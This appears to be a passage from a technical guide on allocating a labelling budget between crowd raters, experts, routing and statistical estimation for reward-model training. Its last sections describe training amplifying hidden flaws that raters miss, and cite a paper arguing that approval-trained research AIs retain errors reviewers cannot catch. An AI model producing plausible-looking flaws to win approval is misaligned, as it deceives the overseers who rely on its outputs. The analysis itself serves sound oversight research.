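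Crowds have also done well at fact-checking, which seems to need research. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professionals researched each article, while the laypeople read only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating from a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

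That is a modest standard, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. The result also depends on how plausible the false stories look. Many false headlines are so implausible that general knowledge is enough to doubt them. But a crowd that reads only the headline can't tell a false story from a true one when both sound equally plausible, and a language model trained to please raters tends to produce false claims that sound plausible.

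These studies conflict less than they appear to. The workers in the study by Snow and colleagues had all the evidence in front of them and needed only an ordinary command of English, so their mistakes were mostly random and averaging removed them. Non-experts on GPQA lacked knowledge that averaging cannot supply. The translations fall in between. Anyone can see that a sentence is clumsy, but only someone who knows both languages well can notice that a fluent sentence has changed the meaning. Experts are therefore most useful where the worse answer reads well and the evidence against it lies outside the text.

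The choice between five general raters at $25 an hour and one expert at $125 depends on the same distinction. In the earlier example, where a tenth of pairs contain a hidden flaw, suppose the expert is right on 85% of ordinary pairs and 70% of flawed ones.

| | Vote of five general raters | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs right | 89.6% | 85.0% |
| Flawed pairs right | 23.5% | 70.0% |
| All pairs right | 83.0% | 83.5% |
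| Score gap learned on flawed pairs | 1.18 in favour of the flawed answer | 0.85 in favour of the sound answer |

The two options give almost the same overall accuracy, but the reward model learns opposite lessons about hidden flaws. A team that compared them by overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer the expert.

### Recent preference data made with experts

In MultiPref, one of the preference collections described earlier, two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label still differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

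Random errors alone could produce about as many reversals, so expertise may not be the cause. Suppose that all four raters are equally skilled, that they never choose a tie, and that each is independently right 82% of the time. On half of the pairs, the two experts would agree with each other and so would the two crowd workers. In 8.8% of those cases, the experts would pick the opposite winner from the crowd workers. Jha could test this explanation by grouping each expert with a crowd worker instead and counting the reversals again.

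The two groups probably do differ, because three AI judges all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. But these pairs have no reference labels, so we can't tell which group was right more often. Jha also ranked six AI models by each group's labels, and the rankings were identical. A team that only wants to rank a few models may therefore gain little from experts. Experts could matter more for training a reward model, because it learns from the individual labels.

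*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used specialists on a larger scale, collecting 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and technology questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Three to five raters judged each pair. They could search the web but not use AI models.

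The raters agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But Wang and colleagues measured this after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which those three still differed widely. Such filtering raises agreement regardless of the raters' skill. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always agree. HelpSteer3's six-point scale weakens the effect but does not remove it. The filter may also delete the best label, because a rater who discovers that a citation is invented is an outlier if the other four trust it.

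Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the ratings from one group of raters at a time to see what each group contributed. They evaluated the models on RM-Bench, which includes answers with small planted errors, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training subset | Pairs in subset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
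| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The science labels did about as well as nearly four times as many general labels. Both the prompts and the raters differed, so skill is only one possible reason. The labels from software engineers gave the lowest score on coding, but the gap between 54.8% and 59.5% is two questions out of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions explain the poor result, because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark measures only correctness.

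Instructions can also make experts more consistent. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, some experts objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on major errors, including major omissions. The share of answers that all three experts judged the same way, as correct or incorrect, rose from 61% to 75%. If the experts erred independently, each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%, and the majority vote's error rate fell from about 6% to 2%. These figures are optimistic, since experts also agree more when told to ignore the details they disagree about. Still, rewriting the instructions cost far less than hiring more people at $250 an hour.

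A team can also hire a few experts to supervise general raters. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 raters compare AI answers about images and videos, while eight experts checked the work at intervals. Raters redid poor labels, and when every answer to a question was bad, they wrote a correct one. They produced more than 120,000 preference pairs within two months, although a question about an image with long answers took over eight minutes on average. At the wages used here, 50 general raters and eight experts cost $2,250 an hour, compared with $6,250 for 50 experts. However, the experts can correct only the mistakes in the labels they check.

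### What experts get wrong

Experts can disagree with each other almost as often as they would if they were guessing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each of the 135 proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

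| Preferences compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong self-reported confidence | 59% | 68% |

Two people who chose by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. If one proposal in each pair was better and the researchers erred independently, the formula from the section on Dawid-Skene would put their accuracy at about 62% for an agreement rate of 53% and 80% for one of 68%. Discussion helped only when combined with strong confidence. But just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met that condition, too few to be sure that the rise from 59% to 68% was not luck. A team that kept only such labels would pay for more than five for each one it kept.

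Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the resulting 92 test pairs 77% of the time. Like the filtering in HelpSteer3, this filter selects clear cases, so the 77% does not measure how well researchers judge proposals in general.

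The recorded discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or better preparation could correct these errors. In 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. These last two kinds of disagreement can remain even after everyone has read all the material carefully.

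The researchers spent only about six minutes alone on each proposal and four in discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that ten minutes is too short for a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often. They also sometimes judged proposals outside their own area, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects match experts to narrower fields.

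GPQA shows the same problem. Its non-experts were highly skilled, many with advanced training in another science, but half an hour of searching did not make up for working outside their field. Even well-matched experts may need to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, which were to design AI experiments, and still paid them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours first. At $125 an hour, that preparation costs $500 to $2,000 per person, which would buy 48 to 192 five-minute expert labels.

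Experts in one field also tend to learn from the same textbooks, so they can share the field's mistakes. As noted earlier, the average correlation between eight experts on dispersion was about 0.55. If current guidelines reverse an older rule about combining two drugs, five doctors who trained under the old rule may all prefer the outdated answer. An audit by other doctors of the same generation would confirm their labels. A newer source, or an expert with different training, is more likely to expose the error.

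AI models can now replace experts on some of these tasks, though not reliably. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached 0.59 with the experts. It fell short of the experts' agreement with each other only on soundness, the quality closest to correctness, where the experts also agreed least. A model that matches experts' average opinion of an idea may still miss a flaw that one careful expert would find. On TASTE, the best model in August 2026 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

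### Finding skilled raters

Raters' own descriptions of their expertise are a poor guide to their skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed English language as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
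| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Students chosen for good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-described experts did no better than the others. Hartmann thinks the recruitment platform's category was too vague and many who ticked it had not studied linguistics. The students did better, but with only seven of them the difference was not statistically significant. A majority vote of the students and the self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time, which fits the pattern for tasks that give raters most of the evidence they need. The best AI model reached 94.5%.

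A team can screen applicants before hiring them by testing them on pairs with known answers, but many weak raters pass short tests. The table gives the chance that applicants of different accuracy pass a 20-pair test that requires at least 16 correct answers, or a 40-pair test that requires at least 33.

| Applicant's true accuracy | 20 pairs | 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 75% | 41% | 18% |
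| 60% | 5% | under 1% |

If half the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 75%, the stronger group makes up 70% of those who pass the short test and 84% of those who pass the long one. If each pair takes five minutes, the long test costs $83 per applicant when applicants are paid $25 an hour and $417 when they are paid $125.

The test should contain the kind of error that the team wants its raters to catch, since obvious pairs select for attention, while pairs with planted flaws select for knowledge or checking. Hartmann excluded people who did badly on attention checks and kept the top half of the rest, whose average accuracy was 78.5%. That accuracy was measured on the same comments used to choose them, so it includes some good luck that would not carry over to new comments. The team should therefore measure its chosen raters again on new pairs.

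**Test questions during the work.** Passing a test once doesn't guarantee later care, so many teams mix pairs with known answers into the ordinary work. Suppose one pair in 20 is a test, and a rater's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. After 400 pairs, or 33 hours of work, the rater will have missed about eight of the 20 test pairs instead of two. Testing one pair in ten would reveal the drop in half the time but double the cost of testing. Test pairs should look like ordinary ones, since raters who recognise them can take care only on those pairs.

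The answer key can also be wrong. Many of Hartmann's raters disagreed with the key on words such as "everyone", which the instructions classed as plural. Hartmann learned from their comments that this rule conflicted with another part of the instructions, and revised the categories for future work. If several good raters miss the same test question, the team should check the question before penalising the raters.

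**Bonuses.** Hartmann paid the crowd workers £15 an hour, a very high rate for the platform, and some still worked inattentively. A bonus for right answers to test questions gives raters a more direct reason to be careful. If raters earn a fixed sum per pair, however, the bonus has to cover the unpaid time that checking takes. Suppose checking takes ten minutes, worth $4.17 to the rater, and raises the chance of a right choice on test pairs from 30% to 80%. With one test pair in ten, the smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is

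4.17 / (0.1 × 0.5) = $83 per right answer

The team would then pay an average of $6.67 per pair in bonuses, more than the $4.17 that the ten minutes would cost at an hourly wage. Paying for the time and adding a small bonus for using it well is cheaper. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would reward shared errors.

**Skipping unfamiliar subjects.** A team also has to decide what raters should do with a pair they do not understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a December 2024 TechCrunch report, described a change at GlobalLogic, the contractor that supplies raters to Google. Under earlier guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were reportedly not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts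 of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. This defence is reasonable if the team records style and accuracy separately and leaves out the accuracy scores of raters who say they lack the knowledge. If each rater gives one overall preference, the rule makes the error in the painkiller example likely, because a rater who understands only the style will choose the fluent answer with the invented trial. The raters' notes could still help a team find, at little cost, pairs to send to an expert. The next section estimates the cost of expert review.

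## Dividing the budget, with a worked example

At the wages used here, a 15-minute expert review costs $31.25, as much as 15 quick labels from a general rater. Few teams can afford an expert review for every pair. How many to buy, and for which pairs, depends on how well a team's own raters find flaws, which a pilot can measure.

### A pilot that varies time, count and skill together

The experiments in the previous sections mostly varied one purchase at a time, on very different tasks, so a team can't combine their results into one budget. Testing each purchase separately on its own pairs isn't enough either, because the value of one depends on the others. For example, extra minutes may help an expert more than a general rater.

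A pilot could use 100 pairs of answers. The team plants a hidden flaw in one answer in each of 60 pairs, and the other 40 are ordinary pairs with reference labels. Six general raters and six experts judge each pair. Within each group, three people get five minutes and three get 15. The team assigns the time limits at random, shows nobody the same pair twice and hides other raters' judgments. Raters choose the better answer and describe any flaw they found.

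A set of four labels, one of each kind, costs $50, so the 1,200 labels cost $15,000. Half-hour reference labels for the 40 ordinary pairs add $2,500. Experts account for most of the cost. A team with less money could test only the general raters first, for $2,500 plus the cost of the reference labels, and add experts if the general raters miss many of the planted flaws.

| What the pilot estimates | How | Choice it informs |
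|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws a rater could ever find (L) and search speed (b) | Planted flaws found in 5 and in 15 minutes | More time or more skill |
| Overlap between raters | Flaws that three raters find together, compared with one | More raters |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Comparison with reference labels | Who should label the easy pairs |
| False alarms | Reported flaws that do not exist | Whether to act on a single report |
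| Time raters really use | Logged minutes | Whether a longer limit leads to more searching |

With 60 planted flaws, the share that a panel of three finds is uncertain by up to 13 percentage points either way, so the pilot can detect large differences between kinds of rater but not small ones. It also can't measure how common hidden flaws are in the real collection, because 40 ordinary pairs would contain only about four if the true rate were 10%.

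### The flaw-finding curve for several raters

The curve from the section on rater time extends easily to several people. A rater who searches for t − d minutes misses a findable flaw with probability exp(−b(t − d)). If k raters search independently and could all find the same flaws, the probability that every one of them misses it is that number multiplied by itself k times. The share that at least one of them finds is therefore

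share of flaws found = L × (1 − exp(−b × k × (t − d)))

The inputs in this example are illustrative guesses. General raters have L = 0.5 and b = 0.1 per minute, and experts have L = 0.9 and b = 0.3 per minute. Both need d = 2 minutes to read the answers.

| | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One general rater | 13% for $2.08 | 36% for $6.25 |
| Three general raters | 30% for $6.25 | 49% for $18.75 |
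| One expert | 53% for $10.42 | 88% for $31.25 |
| Three experts | 84% for $31.25 | 90% for $93.75 |

Ten more minutes add 23 percentage points for a general rater and 35 for an expert. For the same $6.25, one general rater with 15 minutes finds more flaws than three with five minutes each, because the three spend a total of six minutes reading and the one spends two.

The table assumes that all general raters can find the same half of the flaws. Suppose instead that each can find a different half, chosen at random. Three of them would then find 34% of the flaws in five minutes, rather than 30%, and 74% in 15 minutes, rather than 49%. The five-minute difference would be hard to detect in a pilot, but the 15-minute difference would be plain, so the pilot needs several raters working for 15 minutes, not just five.

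### Three plans at the same price

Suppose a team has $100,000 left for labels after paying for the pilot, recruiting and training, and 10% of its pairs contain a hidden flaw. At $10.42 per pair, each of the three plans from the first section covers 9,600 pairs, of which 960 are flawed. The table gives the share of flaws that raters find, first with the inputs above and then after one change at a time.

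| | Five general raters, 5 minutes each | One general rater, 25 minutes | One expert, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Expert searches no faster than a general rater | 39% | 45% | 23% |
| Expert costs $250 an hour, so has only 2.5 minutes | 39% | 45% | 13% |
| Reading takes 3 minutes 20 seconds | 28% | 44% | 35% |
| Each general rater can find a different half | 50% | 45% | 53% |
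| The slow rater stops after 10 minutes | 39% | 28% | 53% |

The expert does best with the original inputs, but that result depends heavily on search speed. To match the slow general rater, the expert has to search about 2.3 times as fast. Long answers also put the expert at a disadvantage, because reading them leaves little time to search. When the two answers together exceed about 650 words, the slow general rater finds more.

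If five quick general raters and one slow one can all find the same flaws, the option with more total search time finds more of them. The five search for 15 minutes in total and the slow rater for 23, so the slow rater finds more, provided they keep working for at least 17 minutes. That is demanding, since Saunders and colleagues' raters chose to spend only about six minutes on a summary. After six minutes, the slow rater would have found only 16% of the flaws.

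The figures for five raters also assume that the team uses the any-flag rule instead of a majority vote.

### Share of flaws against number of pairs

The team could instead buy the cheapest label for as many pairs as possible, or a thorough review of very few. Raters who give one quick general label to each of 48,000 pairs find 13% of the flaws, while experts who spend 15 minutes on each of 3,200 pairs find 88%. Quick labeling still catches more flawed pairs in total, 622 against 282, because it covers 15 times as many pairs. But it misses another 4,178, and the reward model learns from those as well.

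To see what the reward model would learn, suppose a rater who misses the flaw still prefers the sound answer a quarter of the time. Quick general raters are then right on 35% of flawed pairs, as in the earlier examples.

| Plan | Flawed pairs in the collection | Flaws found | Flawed pairs with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general rater, 5 minutes, 48,000 pairs | 4,800 | 622 | 35% |
| Five general raters, 5 minutes each, 9,600 pairs | 960 | 373 | 45% |
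| One general rater, 25 minutes, 9,600 pairs | 960 | 432 | 59% |
| One expert, 5 minutes, 9,600 pairs | 960 | 513 | 65% |
| One expert, 15 minutes, 3,200 pairs | 320 | 282 | 91% |

(With five raters, the majority decides if nobody reports a flaw.)

Below 50%, a reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher. The plan that finds the most flaws therefore produces the worst training data on this point, and even five raters with an any-flag rule stay below 50%.

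Labelling more pairs is clearly better for ordinary pairs, where errors are mostly random. By the measure N(2p − 1)² from the section on labelling more pairs, 43,200 ordinary pairs with 75% accurate labels are worth 10,800 perfect labels. The thorough plan covers only 2,880 ordinary pairs, so it can provide at most 2,880 perfect labels, even with perfect experts. A team that wants both benefits can label many pairs quickly and then pay experts to review some of them.

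### Quick labels first, expert reviews second

Suppose the team spends $50,000 on one quick general label for each of 24,000 pairs, of which 2,400 are flawed. The other $50,000 buys 1,600 expert reviews of 15 minutes each. If the team picks pairs for review at random, about 160 will be flawed.

A team can reach more flawed pairs if it knows where flaws are common. Suppose the fifth of pairs that cite a source contain 60% of the flaws. Their flaw rate is then 30%, three times the average, and 1,600 reviews drawn from this group reach 480 flawed pairs. Using a signal like this to decide which pairs go to reviewers is called routing.

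| | Random choice | Routing that triples the flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed pairs that experts review | 160 | 480 |
| Flawed pairs found in both stages | about 430 | about 670 |
| Right labels on flawed pairs | 38% | 46% |
| The same, counting each expert label four times | 47% | 63% |

In the third row, routing triples the number of flawed pairs that experts see, but most flawed pairs still have only a quick label, and most of those labels are wrong. If every label counts equally in training, the reward model still learns to prefer the flawed answer. Giving each expert label a weight of four reverses that preference, but only if the team also routes the reviews well.

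The team can also leave the riskiest unreviewed pairs out of training. Dropping the 3,200 unreviewed pairs that cite a source raises the share of correct labels on the remaining flawed pairs from 46% to 54% without any extra weight. But it removes 13% of the collection, including many sound answers that cite real sources, so the team should check that the reward model doesn't become worse at judging answers with citations.

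### Choosing pairs for review

Many teams would send pairs on which raters disagree for further rating, which works well when errors are random. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024) simulated raters of known accuracy who made independent mistakes. Their method bought more labels only for items whose answer was still uncertain. With raters who were right 80% to 100% of the time, it reached an error rate of 0.83% using an average of 2.75 labels per item, while a majority vote with five labels on every item reached 0.86%.

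This strategy misses shared errors because raters who make the same error agree. Suppose two general raters judge each pair, and each is right on 75% of ordinary pairs and 35% of flawed ones. They disagree on 37.5% of the ordinary pairs and 45.5% of the flawed ones. Of the pairs they disagree on, 11.9% are flawed, hardly more than the 10% in the whole collection. If the flaws are persuasive enough to fool each rater 90% of the time, the raters disagree on only 18% of flawed pairs. Then just 5.1% of the disputed pairs are flawed, and experts who review only those would see about half as many flawed pairs as they would in a random sample of the same size. The second label would also double the cost of the first stage.

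A better signal comes from something other than the raters' votes, such as the subject of the question, the presence of citations or code, raters' notes that they lacked the necessary knowledge, or the kinds of flaw that earlier audits found. An AI model can also search for errors. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one AI model labelled images and texts, an AI critic estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the most suspicious ones. On most of the data sets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, while saving up to 90% of the human cost. The critic usually worked best when it was a different model from the labeller. But the experiments used classification tasks and treated human labels as correct, so they can't show whether such a critic finds errors that people share.

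Even an imperfect critic may be worth its price. If each check costs $0.20, checking all 24,000 pairs costs $4,800, the price of about 154 expert reviews. If 30% of the pairs the critic selects are flawed, experts would still review about 434 flawed pairs with the remaining 1,446 reviews.

Routing on preference data has had promising results. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) began with labels from GPT-4o and trained a reward model on them. It then ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o had preferred. A large gap suggested that the label was right, while a small or negative gap made it suspect. The method automatically reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and sent the next most suspect ones to human raters, then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

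They tested this on two preference collections, HH-RLHF and TL;DR, the latter made up of summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for about 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel the full collections, trained language models on the results, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model that had received no preference training. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the models trained on the relabeled data.

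| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing helped much more than the same number of human labels on random pairs, and on both collections it beat human labels on every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of doubtful labels. The method also counted each human label four times and left out many of the less certain AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy after five rounds in a smaller test on HH-RLHF was 75.8% instead of 87.7%, hardly better than the 75.0% before any human labels. Counting each human label eight times worked less well than counting it four times. Spreading the labels over several rounds worked better than collecting them all at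 once, but very small batches brought no clear gain, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

However, the study hired no new raters. Xu and colleagues took human labels from the existing collections and altered them before using them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. A language model trained on the altered labels did better than one trained on the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. But they could make shared errors worse, because a reward model that has learned most raters' mistakes may reverse the labels of the few who looked for a source. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the method recovers a cleaned-up majority opinion, and do not show that 6% of labels would be enough to correct errors that most raters share.

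The routing signal has the same blind spot, because wrong labels look reliable if GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently.

### Keeping some reviews random

Every routing rule misses some flawed pairs. In the worked example, 960 of the 2,400 flawed pairs do not cite a source. If experts review only pairs that cite one, the team will learn nothing about the rest and may conclude that only citations cause flaws.

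The team could reserve 400 of its 1,600 reviews for a random sample of the 19,200 pairs that the rule skips. About 20 of the sampled pairs would be flawed. The other 1,200 reviews would find about 360 more, for a total of 380 flawed pairs instead of 480. In return, the team could estimate the flaw rate in the skipped group to within about 2 percentage points. By weighting each group by its size, it could also estimate the overall rate of 10% to within about 1.8 points. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,100 reviews to match that precision.

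The random reviews also serve as the audit. They cost $12,500, or an eighth of the budget, while the 456 half-hour audits in the earlier section cost $28,500. Reviewers miss more errors in shorter reviews, so the team should apply the earlier correction for errors that auditors overlook. An eighth is a reasonable starting point if the team doesn't yet know where its flaws are. If the team finds hardly any flaws outside the routed group in several random samples, it can move some of the money back to routing.

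### Estimating an error rate from cheap and careful labels

Sometimes the team only wants to know how common flaws are, without correcting each one. It can then run a cheap check on many pairs and a careful review on a few. Tenenbein worked out the best mix in 1970. In the method as Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, describes it, the team applies the cheap check to n pairs and draws m of them at random for careful review. The reviews reveal how often the cheap check is wrong, so the team can correct its result on all n pairs. If p is the true share of flawed pairs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

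p × (1 − p) × (K / n + (1 − K) / m)

K is the squared correlation between the cheap result and the careful one. It is 0 if the cheap check carries no information and 1 if it always matches the careful review. For a fixed budget, the best share of pairs to review carefully is

m / n = √((1 − K) / (K × R))

where R is the price of a careful review divided by the price of a cheap check. If the result exceeds 1, the team should review every pair in the sample carefully.

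Quick reports from general raters are cheap but work poorly as a check for hidden flaws. If raters report 13% of the real flaws and wrongly report a flaw in 5% of sound pairs, K is only about 0.01. With R = 15, the formula gives a share above 1, so the team should buy only careful reviews.

A good AI checker would change the result. If one costs $0.20 per pair, flags 70% of flawed pairs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, then K is about 0.37, R is about 156, and the best share is about 10%. With $10,000, the team can buy 2,910 checks and 301 expert reviews and estimate the flaw rate to within about 2.8 percentage points. If it spends everything on 320 expert reviews, the margin is 3.3 points. Reaching 2.8 points with expert reviews alone would take 453 reviews and cost about $14,200.

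A cheap check can cost more than it saves, even when the best share is below 1. Comparing the two variances at equal cost shows that it pays for itself only if

K > 4R / (1 + R)²

With R = 15, K has to exceed 0.23. With R = 156, anything above 0.03 is enough.

Erdem extended the method to three levels, which could be an AI check, a general rater and an expert. In one example, the second classifier costs ten times as much as the first, and the third costs 50 times as much. Using the second on a third of the items and the most expensive on a tenth gives a variance 34% lower than careful classification alone, and 12% lower than a two-level design using the cheapest classifier. If the second and third classifiers cost only two and six times as much as the first, the three-level design is worse than careful classification alone. Erdem also warns that the cheap results must come first, because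 someone who knows the careful result may adjust the cheap one to match, which makes the cheap method look more accurate than it is.

Repeating the cheap check is an alternative to careful reviews. *Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people, a $1 test that is right 95% of the time and a perfect test that costs $100. With $10,000, researchers can give about 800 people the cheap test and about 11.5% of them the perfect test as well, or give 5,000 people the cheap test twice. The second design's standard error for the disease rate is about a third as large. But it works only if the two cheap tests err independently, so it would underestimate the rate of flaws that most quick raters miss.

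Prediction-powered inference (PPI) applies the same principle to predictions from AI models. The team averages the predictions for all items and adds the average correction from the items with careful labels. In the example above, the AI checker flags 11.5% of all pairs. If it overstates the flaw rate by 1.5 points among the pairs that experts review, the corrected estimate is 10%. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

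Earlier versions of PPI left the ratio of cheap to expensive labels to the user. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best ratio from the two prices and the cheap rater's average error. If the cheap scores are well calibrated, the formula reduces to Tenenbein's. The paper also shows that an item's chance of getting an expensive label should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it. An item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to get an expensive label, up to a maximum probability of 1.

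When items have different chances of getting an expensive label, the estimate has to correct for the difference. An error found on an item with a one-in-twenty chance counts twenty times, to represent similar items that nobody checked. Every item must have some chance of selection, because otherwise the checked items cannot represent it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rules on comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. The selective rule needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required to estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The expensive labels were majority votes over ten judgements by a Gemini model, and the cheap ones came from a small model trained to imitate them, so the saving might be smaller with human experts. On a question-answering data set with human labels, selecting items by uncertainty did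 little better than sampling at the best fixed rate, mainly because the cheap rater's uncertainty did not reliably indicate when it was wrong.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposed collecting more labels where a model is uncertain. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that this can give noisier results than random sampling when the uncertainty scores are inaccurate. They mix the two methods, relying more on random sampling when the scores are poor. In one simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), uncertainty-based sampling worked best with a median weight of 75% on uniform random sampling, although the paper's own method did not systematically need such mixing.

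Other recent methods handle several cheap raters with different prices. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, choose a suitable set of AI predictors for each item and collect more careful labels where those predictors leave more uncertainty. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shifts from cheap predictors to more accurate, expensive ones as the budget grows. A team with a single AI checker can start more simply. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample, then adding steps only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost. For example, the team could sort pairs into a few groups by score and draw a random sample from each.

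### How exact the division has to be

The exact mix matters little for estimating an error rate. In the example with the AI checker, the best share of expert reviews is about 10%. Halving it to 5% or doubling it to 20% raises the variance by only about 3% for the same money, so a rough estimate of K from the pilot is good enough.

The exact split of a training budget may also matter little in some cases. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines how to divide a budget between example answers, which a model learns to imitate, and data for reinforcement learning or preference training. On most tasks, splits across 55% to 75% of the possible range achieved at least 90% of the best score. Splits that worked well for small models usually worked for larger ones too. The researchers put the computing cost at no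 more than $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human label, so such trials are cheap once the labels exist. The study did not compare kinds of rater, but a team could use the same approach to test different mixtures of quick and expert labels on a small reward model.

Splitting the budget between quick labels and expert reviews takes more care when flaws are hidden, because a small change in the split can reverse what the reward model learns. The table shows the two-stage plan with routing again, with each expert label counted four times.

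| Spending on expert reviews | Pairs with a quick label | Right labels on flawed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 33,600 | 50% |
| $50,000 | 24,000 | 63% |
| $70,000 | 14,400 | 79% |

At $30,000, right and wrong labels are equally common, so the reward model learns nothing useful about the flaw. A team with these numbers should first buy enough expert reviews to bring the share of right labels well above 50%, then spend the rest on quick labels for more pairs.

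## Rechecking labels as the model learns from them

The plans in the previous section assume that raters judge a fixed share of flawed pairs correctly. That share changes once a model has trained on their labels, because training discourages the flaws raters notice and can encourage the ones they miss. A budget split that worked for one model may therefore fail for the next.

### How training changes the flaws

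Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a plain flaw and another 5% contain a hidden one. When raters compare a flawed answer with a sound one, they pick the sound one 90% of the time if the flaw is plain and 35% if it is hidden. By the formula from the first section, with β = 1, a round of training divides the odds of a plain flaw relative to a sound answer by 9 and multiplies the odds of a hidden one by 1.86 (0.65 / 0.35). A second round with new labels from the same raters repeats the effect.

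| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a plain flaw | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Answers with a hidden flaw | 5.0% | 9.3% | 16.1% |
| Flawed pairs on which a rater is right | 63% | 38% | 35% |

The raters are as skilled at the end as at the start, and the first round hardly changes the total share of flawed answers. But their labels on flawed pairs go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

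Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a similar argument about AI systems that do research. They expect training for human approval to leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. The paper does not test these claims experimentally.

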